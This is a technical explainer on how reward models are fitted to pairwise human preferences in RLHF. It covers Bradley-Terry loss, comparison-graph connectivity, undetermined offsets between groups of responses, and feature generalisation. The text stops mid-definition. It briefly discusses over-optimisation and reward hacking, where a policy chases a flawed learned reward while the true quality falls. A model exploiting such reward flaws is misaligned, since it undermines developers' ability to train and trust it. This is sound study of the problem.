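# Which responses a reward model has been taught to compare: coverage in training from preference comparisons

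## How a reward model is trained from compared responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a score. In its vocabulary, the language model is a policy, because it can respond to the same prompt (a question or an instruction) in many ways, each with some probability. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns the score, a single number called the reward. Developers first fit the reward model to human choices between responses, then adjust the policy so that its responses receive higher rewards.

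The reward model learns about people's preferences from the pairs of responses that labellers compared. During optimisation, it scores whatever the policy writes, including responses unlike any the labellers read. Coverage is how well the compared responses represent those that developers will use the reward model to score. Where coverage is poor, the reward model still returns a score, and developers cannot tell from the score alone that it is a guess.

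In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe verifiable rewards, such as answer checks in mathematics and unit tests in code, as the current standard. For open-ended tasks, they describe an alternative called rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies to each response. They argue that preference reward models remain valuable for work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and nobody can fully describe it in writing.

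### Why labellers compare and do not score

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers commonly train reward models on relative orderings of responses and keep any individual scores, such as marks out of ten, as side information. One reason is that some labellers mark more generously than others, and the same labeller's standard can drift over an afternoon. Asking labellers to choose between two responses avoids that problem.

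Two scores show which item is higher and by how much, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that converting scores into orderings is harmless only if scoring and comparing carry the same kind of noise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparing version, and then converted the scores into orderings. For distances between cities, 46% of the orderings derived from scores were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Comparing had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. These results indicate that the two kinds of judgement carry different noise, so people apparently do not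 compare two things by first scoring each.

The advantage of comparisons over scores may be smaller for the judgements that matter in RLHF. Of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance was the closest to judging a chatbot's prose. The taglines had no correct order, so the researchers measured how often people's orderings disagreed. The rate was 31% when the orderings were derived from scores and 29% when people compared taglines directly, the smallest gap of the seven tasks. A comparison also gives only one bit of information, less than a score from 0 to 100, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better overall only if its noise is low enough.

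Researchers have still favoured comparisons in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose. The researchers found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning their preferences. Judging a response is also easier than writing one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a labeller who could write neither poem can still say which is better.

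A comparison records which response the labeller preferred, but not how good either one is. The preferred response may be false or badly written if the other one was worse. In some labelling interfaces, labellers also rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two before training.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

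To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that item *i* beats item *j* at the strength of *i* divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a reward *r* turns this into

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

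Here *x* is the prompt, *y* and *y′* are two responses to it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the model predicts that the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

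The assumption lets the model use compared pairs to predict preferences between other pairs. Suppose that labellers prefer response A to response B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The difference in reward is 1 for each pair, so A's reward is 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that labellers would prefer A to C 88% of the time, though nobody compared them. But real labellers can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no assignment of rewards reproduces their preferences.

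Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred *y⁺* to *y⁻*, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

and training minimises its average over all labelled pairs. If the reward model places the preferred response 1 above the other, the loss is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If it places the preferred response 1 below, the loss is 1.31.

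Suppose 100 labellers compare responses A and B, and 73 prefer A while 27 prefer B. Giving the two responses equal rewards produces an average loss of 0.69. A difference of 1 in favour of A reduces the loss to 0.58, but a difference of 2 gives 0.67, because going from 1 to 2 raises the total loss on the 27 labels for B by more than it lowers the total loss on the 73 for A. The minimum is almost exactly at 1, so the disagreement among labellers determines the size of the difference. If all 100 had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and only some other restraint, such as a limit on the size of the parameters, would stop the difference from growing.

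The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 3 and 2 produce the same loss as 103 and 102. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Practitioners therefore have to set the level of the rewards themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI shifted the rewards for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models, so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread because they considered the position of the rewards "underdetermined". More importantly, the loss has no separate term for the difference between two responses that nobody compared.

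### Comparison distribution and margin

A pair's weight in the loss depends on how often labellers compared the two responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this frequency the comparison distribution. For each prompt, it gives the share of its comparisons that were between each pair of responses, regardless of which response won. If a prompt has 100 labelled comparisons, 60 between A and B and 40 between B and C, the comparison distribution is 0.6 for A–B, 0.4 for B–C and 0 for A–C.

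They then show that the expected loss is the sum of a constant, which training cannot change, and an average mismatch between the labellers' preference probabilities and the reward model's, weighted by the comparison distribution. The mismatch for each pair is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If some assignment of rewards fits the labellers' preferences, and the network can represent it, minimising the expected loss recovers the correct probabilities for every pair with nonzero weight in the comparison distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee for pairs with zero weight, though the Bradley-Terry assumption sometimes determines their probabilities indirectly, as when comparisons of A with B and B with C determine the probability that A is preferred to C.

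The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the reward model makes some error in each margin, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The true reward is the score that would reproduce the labellers' preferences over all responses, including those never compared, and the learned reward is the score the trained model gives. The learned reward can order two responses differently from the true reward if their true margin is small relative to the error. An error of 0.3 leaves the order intact when the true margin is 2, but can reverse it when the true margin is 0.2, where labellers themselves pick the better response only 55% of the time.

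Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data with 16 items whose true rewards they knew. They spaced the rewards evenly, which kept the ranking but widened the smallest margins, and then drew new comparisons using the adjusted rewards. The learned ranking became more accurate, though the improvement shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A wide margin makes a pair easy to order, but the reward model may not have to compare that pair when it is used to train the policy.

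### From sampled responses to an optimised policy

The usual sequence for language models appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied it to summaries of Reddit posts:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from existing policies and other sources, and have labellers choose between pairs of them.
2. Fit a reward model to the choices.
3. Optimise the policy against the reward model by reinforcement learning.

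Developers can repeat the cycle, with the improved policy supplying new responses for comparison.

InstructGPT's training added a preliminary stage, in which the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by labellers. This produced a policy that already followed instructions. They then collected rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. The reward model began as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with the last layer, which predicts the next word, replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the final stage, the developers used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model now scored the responses.

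Labellers on the project ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but the pairs are far from independent, and the dataset holds less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. When the developers shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt together in a single training step prevented the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

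The labels were also noisy. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is close to the 73% that goes with a reward difference of 1 only by coincidence, because two labellers also agree when both pick the worse response. If the reward difference were the same for every pair and the labellers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.6. This conversion is rough because actual reward differences vary from pair to pair.

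During optimisation, the developers subtracted a penalty from the learned reward. The penalty grew as the policy moved away from the reference policy (the policy before optimisation). It was meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### Where the compared pairs and the needed pairs part

Step 3 of the sequence changes the policy, and therefore the responses that the reward model has to score. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from policies trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller part came from policies already optimised by reinforcement learning. As optimisation proceeds, responses that were rare in the labelled data can become common, so the labelled pairs can differ from the pairs that the policy will produce.

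Baldo and colleagues draw 16 responses to each prompt from the policy and score each by its reward minus the average of the 16. Training then makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Every update therefore depends on differences in reward among responses that the current policy has just written, and 16 responses form 120 pairs. The obvious way to teach the reward model these comparisons is to label responses from the policy being trained. Lambert calls this an important assumption behind the collection of preference data, but concedes that its necessity "is not well documented". The published accounts of Llama 2 and the early Claude models do, however, describe repeated rounds of training.

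A different mismatch can arise even if the policy never changes, when labellers compare responses within groups but not across them. Suppose a prompt has four responses from an older model and four from a newer one, and labellers compare every pair within each group. The data then cover all eight responses, each in three comparisons, but of the 28 possible pairs, the 16 that join an older response to a newer one are missing. No chain of comparisons connects the two groups the way B linked A to C earlier. If a policy sometimes writes like the older model and sometimes like the newer one, those 16 differences will shape its behaviour. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the comparisons connect all the items, since otherwise one could add a constant to every reward in one group and fit the data equally well.

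## Checking which reward differences the comparisons determine

A developer can find gaps like the one between the older and the newer model's responses before training anything. The check needs only the list of compared pairs, without the labels. It uses the comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that labellers compared. For one prompt, the procedure is:

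1. Draw a line between every two responses that labellers compared, whichever won.
2. Start at any response and mark everything that a path of lines reaches from it. The marked responses form a group.
3. Start again at an unmarked response, and continue until every response belongs to a group.
4. Count one offset per group. An offset is a constant that one can add to every reward in the group without changing the fit to the data.

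If all the responses fall into one group, the graph is connected and the comparisons determine every reward difference. Adding the same constant to all the rewards leaves these differences unchanged. If there are several groups, no labeller compared a response in one group with a response in another, so the comparisons do not determine the reward offsets between groups. With *k* groups, *k* − 1 independent offsets are undetermined.

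The number of comparisons is a poor guide to the number of groups. Connecting *N* responses takes at least *N* − 1 comparisons, so nine responses with seven comparisons must form at least two groups. But the eight responses from the older and the newer model had twelve comparisons, five more than the minimum, and still formed two groups.

Statisticians often work with the graph Laplacian, a matrix *L* with one row and one column per response. For any list of numbers *v*, one for each response,

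vᵀLv = Σ w_jk (v_j − v_k)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs and *w_jk* is the share of the comparisons that were between *j* and *k*. The sum is zero exactly when *v* has a single value throughout each group. It follows that *L* has as many zero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its own axes) as the graph has groups. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an upper bound on the squared error in the estimated rewards, with the second-smallest eigenvalue of *L* in the denominator. With two disjoint groups, that eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite. In the paper's terms, the rewards are then not identifiable, which is why it assumes a connected graph. It removes the one remaining offset by requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

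### Why the training loss leaves the offsets free

The proof takes a few lines. Let *r* be any assignment of rewards and let the groups be *G₁* to *G_k*. Choose a constant *c_g* for each group and define new rewards *r′(y) = r(y) + c_g* for every response *y* in group *G_g*. The two responses in a compared pair always belong to the same group, so

r′(y⁺) − r′(y⁻) = (r(y⁺) + c_g) − (r(y⁻) + c_g) = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻).

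The loss for the pair is −log σ of this difference, so it stays the same. This holds for every labelled pair, so the average loss over them is also unchanged.

Collecting ten times as many labels on the same pairs would give more precise estimates of the reward differences within each group, but it still wouldn't determine the offsets between groups. The proof also holds for any other loss that uses only the difference between the two rewards. This includes the loss for the Thurstone model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

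Asking labellers how strongly they prefer one response does not help either. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, train reward models on signals of preference strength, such as how far several labellers agreed about a pair. They accept that their method has the same limits as Bradley-Terry here, although the extra signal may help when data are scarce. Even if labellers reported the exact margin for every compared pair, the offset would cancel out of each margin. It would not cancel if labellers scored responses individually, because adding an offset to a response's reward changes how well it matches the score. Scores on a common scale could therefore determine the distance between two groups, but they would bring back the problem of labellers whose standards differ or drift.

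Conversely, if the graph is connected, a path of compared pairs joins any two responses, and adding up the reward differences along the path gives the difference between those two responses. So if the data determine the reward difference for every compared pair, they also determine it for every other pair.

A reward difference that the comparisons determine can still be wrong. The recovery guarantee from Pukdee and colleagues does not extend to pairs that nobody compared. They define the preference probability for a pair as the share of its comparisons that one response won. For an uncompared pair, that share is zero divided by zero, so the data provide no target. Only the Bradley-Terry assumption justifies predicting the preference between A and C from their comparisons with B. A chain of comparisons without a loop cannot contradict that assumption, because the reward difference for each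 link can be set to fit that link's labels. Comparing A with C closes the loop and makes it possible to find a contradiction.

### Six responses in two groups

Suppose one prompt has six responses. A1, A2 and A3 have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, while B1, B2 and B3 have true rewards of 0, −1 and −2. Labellers compare every pair within A and every pair within B, but never an A with a B. The comparison graph is two separate triangles, so each group has its own arbitrary offset, and the comparisons don't determine the reward difference between an A and a B.

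One reward model might learn the true rewards. Another might learn the true rewards for A but add 6 to those for B, giving 6, 5 and 4. If labellers compare all six within-group pairs equally often and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, both models have an expected loss of 0.51 per comparison. Both put the six within-group pairs in the right order with the right margins. But the second model puts all nine cross pairs in the wrong order, so it orders only 6 of the 15 possible pairs correctly.

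Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model can pick the best response without accurate margins, as long as it preserves the order of the true reward. The second model does not preserve even the order. It scores B1 highest, with a true reward of 0, although the best available response is A1, with a true reward of 3.

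In optimisation with a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times *e^(r/β)*, where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is the weight on the KL divergence. If the reference policy gives all six responses equal probability and *β* is 1, the factors for the A responses under the true rewards are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. Those for the B responses add up to 1.5, so group B receives 1.5 / 31.7, or 4.7%, of the probability. Adding 6 to every B reward multiplies each factor in that group by *e⁶*, about 403, which raises group B's total to 606 and its share to 95.3%.

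In this example, the true rewards in B are 3 lower than those in A. If *c* is the offset added to B, B's share is σ((c − 3)/β). The table gives results for several offsets with *β* = 1. The last column is the average true reward of the optimised policy's responses.

| Offset added to B | Cross pairs in the wrong order | Highest-scoring response (true reward) | Share of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
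| −3 | 0 of 9 | A1 (3) | 0.2% | 2.57 |
| 0 | 0 of 9 | A1 (3) | 4.7% | 2.43 |
| 1.5 | 1 of 9 | A1 (3) | 18.2% | 2.03 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 9 | A1 (3) | 37.8% | 1.44 |
| 3.5 | 6 of 9 | B1 (0) | 62.2% | 0.71 |
| 4.5 | 8 of 9 | B1 (0) | 81.8% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 9 of 9 | B1 (0) | 95.3% | −0.28 |

Every row has the same training loss. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.5, so an offset above about 3.8 makes the optimised policy worse than the policy it started from. A negative offset is harmless here because group B really is worse, but a developer can't learn that from the within-group comparisons. A trained network's offset depends on how it generalises from the responses in its data.

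A heavier KL penalty would reduce the damage but not remove it. With an offset of 6, group B still receives 82% of the probability at *β* = 2, compared with 99.8% at *β* = 0.5.

A linking comparison, between responses from two otherwise disjoint groups, would make the loss depend on the offset. Suppose a labeller prefers A1 to B1. The loss on that label is 0.05 under the true rewards and 3.05 with 6 added to every reward in group B. The number of linking comparisons needed depends on which pairs they join and how noisy the labels are.

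Changing the loss instead may only hide the problem. Sun and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers, which treat each response separately as a winner or a loser and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. In their experiments, these classifiers often outperformed Bradley-Terry models, especially when many labels were wrong. Adding an offset to one group's scores changes a classifier's loss, so the loss now determines the distance between the groups. But A1 and B1 both win 81% of their comparisons, since each meets only weaker members of its own group. A perfectly fitted classifier would therefore give A1 and B1 the same score, and likewise A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. The learned distance between the groups would be 0 instead of the true 3, and half the probability would go to group B.

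### Estimates that run to infinity

A connected graph does not guarantee usable estimates, because the direction of the wins also matters. In a directed version of the graph, an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, with arrows both ways between two responses that have each beaten the other. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026), Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model has a unique, finite best fit if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. For example, if A1 beats A2 and A2 beats A3, then A3 must also have beaten A1 or A2, because otherwise no chain would lead from A3 to any other response.

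A small extension of the offset argument explains Ford's condition. Suppose we add a constant *c* to the rewards of all responses in some set *S*. This doesn't change the loss on pairs wholly inside or wholly outside *S*, so only the comparisons between *S* and the rest matter. If there are none, the loss is the same for every *c*, as with disjoint groups. If *S* won all of them, the loss keeps falling as *c* grows and never reaches a minimum. If *S* lost all of them, the same happens as *c* goes to minus infinity. If each side has won at least once, the loss eventually rises in both directions, with a lowest point in between. Ford's condition requires wins in both directions for every choice of *S*.

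For example, suppose we add one label to the within-group data for the six responses, from a comparison between A3 and B1. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, so a labeller prefers A3 with probability 73%. If the labeller prefers A3, the loss on that label is 0.31 when group B has no offset, 0.02 when the offset is −3 and 0.001 when it is −6. The graph is now connected and the model ranks the cross-group pairs correctly, but the estimated distance between the groups grows without limit because a larger distance always lowers the loss.

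In the other 27% of cases, the labeller prefers B1. The best fit then raises group B's rewards without limit, so that single label puts all nine cross pairs in the wrong order. With 100 labels for the same pair, split 73 to 27 in favour of A3, the best fit puts the offset close to the correct value of zero.

Reward-model datasets usually fail Ford's condition, and most also fail the simpler test of connection. Sun and colleagues note that *N* responses typically have only *N*/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. Each pair is then disconnected from the rest, and its winner never loses. They contrast this with a public chatbot arena where 130 models had been compared in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. The arena needs scores only for those 130 models, while a reward model has to score responses that have never appeared in any comparison.

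A longer ranking connects more responses, but each response still beats only those ranked below it. When an InstructGPT labeller ranked nine responses, the ranking compared every response with every other, yet the top one never lost. If each response had its own freely adjustable reward, the best fit to that ranking would push all nine rewards apart without limit.

In practice, the estimates stay finite for other reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar rewards to similar responses and so cannot adjust each one freely. Stopping training early has the same effect. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* assumes a known upper limit on the size of the rewards and proves that the worst-case error becomes infinite without one. With one-sided labels, the size of a learned difference therefore depends more on these constraints than on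 how strongly people prefer the winner.

Developers can also create one-sided data by design. Pukdee and colleagues consider synthetic comparisons in which a "good" generator supplies the preferred response and a "bad" generator independently supplies the rejected one. Such data always fit the Bradley-Terry model, and a response's reward is the logarithm of how many times likelier the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. A response that the good generator produces 4% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time has a reward of log 4, or 1.39. If the bad generator never produces it, the reward is infinite. When the two generators share no responses, the comparison graph can still be connected, since every good response may be compared with every bad one. But no good response ever loses, so the data give no basis for ranking the good responses against each other.

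Nearly every pair in a typical dataset forms its own group, so a graph of single responses would make almost any dataset look undetermined. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the classical result carries over to neural networks in that learned rewards are comparable only between items, or features of items, linked by similar training comparisons. A developer can therefore draw a coarser graph whose points are kinds of response, grouped for example by source model, language, length or subject. A line between two kinds means that labellers compared at least one response of the first kind with one of the second.

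This coarser check relies on the network generalizing from one response to others of the same kind, and on the developer having chosen kinds that matter. The older and the newer model are still two points with no line between them. A developer who sorted the same responses only by length might find every length band joined to the next and miss the gap.

### One offset for every prompt

Some groups are disjoint because labellers usually choose between two responses to the same prompt, so no line joins responses to different prompts. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and a dataset with that many prompts has at least 33,000 offsets.

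These per-prompt offsets don't matter when developers only rank responses to the same prompt. Suppose the learned reward for every response to a prompt is too high by *b*. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* responses gives the same result, because all *N* rewards rise equally. In the training method that Baldo and colleagues use, *b* is in both each response's reward and the average of the 16, so subtracting the average removes it. The KL-penalised policy is also unchanged, because every response's factor is multiplied by *e^(b/β)*, and dividing by the sum of the factors cancels this multiplier. Offsets between disjoint groups of responses to a single prompt, such as A and B, can change these results because they shift the rewards of some competing responses and not others.

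Problems arise when someone uses the level of a reward. A common case is keeping every answer with a reward above a fixed threshold, for instance to build a training set. Suppose there are two answers to a request for code and two to a request for a poem, and the reward model has an offset of −3 for the first prompt and +3 for the second.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code, first answer | 2 | −1 |
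| Code, second answer | −1 | −4 |
| Poem, first answer | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Poem, second answer | −2 | 1 |

A threshold of 0 keeps the first answer to each prompt under the true rewards, but under the learned rewards it keeps both poems and rejects both pieces of code. The filter rejects the best of the four answers and keeps the worst, even though the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

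Average rewards have the same problem. A policy whose answers average 4 on code and 1 on poems is not necessarily better at code. If a developer tests the policy on prompts that are 80% code and 20% poems, and later on an even mix, its average reward falls from 3.4 to 2.5, though the policy has not changed. Comparing two policies on the same prompts avoids this, because each prompt's offset affects both averages equally.

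Kaufmann and colleagues write that if labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, comparing the rewards of a poem and a program is "not grounded". Averaging over many prompts does not solve this, because the network may add a similar offset to the rewards for all code prompts and a different offset to the rewards for all poem prompts.

Adding one constant to all the rewards, as OpenAI did when it set the average for labellers' own responses to zero, cannot correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. A better filter would subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the offset, and apply the threshold to the difference. This would test whether an answer is better than the reference by a set margin, not whether it is good enough, so a poor answer to a hard prompt can still pass if the reference answer is also poor. The reference answer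 must also belong to the same group as the answers being tested, or the difference between their rewards is itself arbitrary.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labellers could instead link the prompts directly, by choosing between an answer to one prompt and an answer to another. The Bradley-Terry loss works the same way for such pairs, and Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They tested comparisons across prompts on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, using responses from three open language models and a fine-tuned version of each.

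Existing reward models replaced human labellers. They scored the two responses in each pair, and a noise rule made the label more likely to be wrong when the scores were close. In the main comparison, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 labels, using either pairs of responses to the same prompt or pairs drawn at random across prompts. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the existing reward models scored its choice.

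The models trained on cross-prompt pairs made better choices. Sun and colleagues call the improvement substantial but show its size only in charts. The more than 12,000 runs they report cover every experiment in the paper, including the tests of classifiers and of different noise levels, not just the cross-prompt comparison.

They attribute the gain to wider gaps between the compared answers. Answers from one model to one prompt tend to be of similar quality, while answers to different prompts also differ because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed around each prompt's average with a variance of 1, and the averages are also normally distributed across prompts with a variance of 1. The difference between two answers then has a variance of 2 within a prompt and 4 across prompts. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model would pick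 the better answer 72.5% of the time within a prompt and 77.8% of the time across prompts.

A further experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They scored ten responses to each prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the two middle-ranked responses or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses at all, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs was smaller when the same-prompt pairs contained the best and worst responses. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as narrow as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that cross-prompt pairs would help with ordinary datasets. But a developer who can find more varied responses to the same prompt could get much of the benefit without comparing responses to different prompts.

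Wider gaps are also harder to measure accurately, because when one answer nearly always wins, a small error in its estimated probability of winning becomes a large error in the reward difference. Moving the estimate from 50% to 50.5% changes the difference by 0.02, while moving it from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.70. For this reason, Sun and colleagues' own theory favours comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Their experiments scored whether the right response was chosen, which requires only that the rewards be in the correct order, so they would not reveal errors in the size of the differences.

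The experiments also do not show whether cross-prompt comparisons correct the offsets between prompts. Each test was a choice among 500 responses to one prompt, where the offset cancels, so the reported gain must have come from better ranking within prompts. Testing the offsets would require trustworthy labels and a task such as filtering answers to many prompts with one threshold. The experiments used reward models in place of human labellers. If those models had learned only from same-prompt pairs, as most do, their scores would contain arbitrary offsets between prompts, and a model trained on their labels would learn those offsets. Human labellers would avoid that problem, but they would have to decide whether a good answer to an easy question is better than a fair answer to a hard one, and Sun and colleagues did not test how consistently people can do so.

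## Predicting how the reward model fills the gaps

The offset argument suits a table of scores, where training can change one response's score without changing the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so a label on two short answers also changes the rewards of long answers that nobody compared with them. One might therefore object that the offset between disjoint groups is never undetermined, because a trained network always gives it some definite value.

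A definite distance can still be wrong. If the labels don't set it, it comes from the features that the network computes, the values its parameters had before training, or the restraints that keep those parameters from growing. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, standard preference training relies entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is. To judge a pair that was never compared, a developer has to work out what the network will generalise from.

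### Rewards as weighted sums of features

The easiest case to analyse is a linear reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward has the form

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Dφ_D(x, y).

Each φ is a feature, a number computed from the prompt and the response, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. In a language model, the features usually come from the last hidden layer, which outputs a long list of unnamed numbers. The examples below use named features because they are easier to follow.

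For a compared pair, *d_k* is the preferred response's value of feature *k* minus the rejected response's, and *p* is the probability the model gives the labeller's choice. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight *w_k* is −(1 − *p*)·*d_k*. If *d_k* is zero in every compared pair, the slope is always zero and the labels never change *w_k*.

If the six responses from before, in groups A and B, have a feature "is long" that is 0 for every A and 1 for every B, its weight adds the same amount to every B and nothing to any A, so the weight is the offset between the groups. Both responses in a within-group pair have the same value for this feature, so the labels don't affect its weight. A weight that starts at 0.5 stays at 0.5 unless the developer also penalises large weights, a common form of regularisation, which shrinks it to 0. A weight of 0 still amounts to an assumption that length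 doesn't matter, which no label supports.

In this case, a good reply to the objection is that the same weights apply to every prompt. If labellers compared long with short answers to other prompts, those labels determine the weight on length, and therefore also the difference in reward between A and B. This is how a dataset of thousands of disconnected pairs can train a useful reward model. But it works only if length has the same value for every prompt, and labellers who like long essays may dislike a long answer to a yes-or-no question. A more flexible network could have separate features for length in essays and length in answers to simple questions, but then the labels on essays would no longer determine the weight for simple questions.

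Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same limit. Let Σ be the average, over compared pairs, of the matrix *ddᵀ*, where *d* lists the differences in all *D* features. With *n* comparisons, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy, with high probability,

(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ C · D/n,

where *w* are the true weights and *C* is a constant that also depends on how high that probability has to be. The left side is the mean squared error in the margins of the compared pairs. An error in the weight on "is long" contributes nothing to it, so the bound allows that error to be any size. Accurate margins on the labelled pairs are therefore not enough for a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which picking the highest-scoring response costs at least 0.1 in expected true reward.

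### A feature that both groups share

We can add a feature that varies within the groups, such as factual accuracy, measured by the number of correct statements. The table gives two versions of the example with the same true rewards. In one, the long answers contain few correct statements. In the other, they contain more correct statements than the short answers, but also a lot of padding that readers dislike.

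| Response | Is long | True reward | Correct statements if B is thin | Correct statements if B is padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| B3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |

Within each group, one more correct statement raises the true reward by 1, so with enough labels training sets the weight on correct statements to 1. If regularisation holds the weight on "is long" at 0, the learned reward is the number of correct statements. When B is thin, this reward orders all 15 pairs correctly with no linking comparisons. All nine cross pairs are in the wrong order when B is padded. The result is then the same as adding 6 to every B reward, which earlier gave group B 95.3% of the optimised policy's probability.

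Labellers would make the same choices in both versions, so the developer can't tell from the labels which version applies. A shared feature gives the right distance between the groups only if their other differences don't affect the true reward, or happen to cancel out. In the padded version, length has a true weight of −6, and only a comparison between a long and a short answer could reveal it.

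A feature that varies within pairs can also mislead the reward model if it always varies together with another feature. Suppose B's answers are thin but very confidently worded. On a scale of confident wording, A1, A2 and A3 score 3, 2 and 1, while B1, B2 and B3 score 9, 8 and 7. Labellers care only about correct statements. In every within-group pair, the better response leads by the same amount in confidence and in correct statements, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. If both weights start at 0, they receive identical updates and end at 0.5 each. The learned rewards are then 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 for A and 6, 5 and 4 for B. Eight of the nine cross pairs are in the wrong order, although both features varied in every comparison.

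Labellers could fix this without a linking comparison by comparing two short answers with the same number of correct statements but different degrees of confidence. They would choose each half the time, so the weight on confidence would fall to 0 and the distance between A and B would be correct. The previous section's coarser graph, whose points are kinds of response, can therefore indicate a problem where there is none when features generalise well, and can fail to show a real one when two features always vary together.

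### The connectivity degree

Inspecting features one at a time is impossible when there are thousands without names. Pukdee and colleagues define a single number for the purpose, the connectivity degree. It says how well, in the worst case, agreement on the training pairs guarantees agreement on the test pairs. Let *P* be the comparison distribution of the training data, *Q* the distribution of test responses and *H* the set of reward functions that the model can represent. Then

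λ(P, Q; H) = the lowest value, over f and g in H, of E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g).

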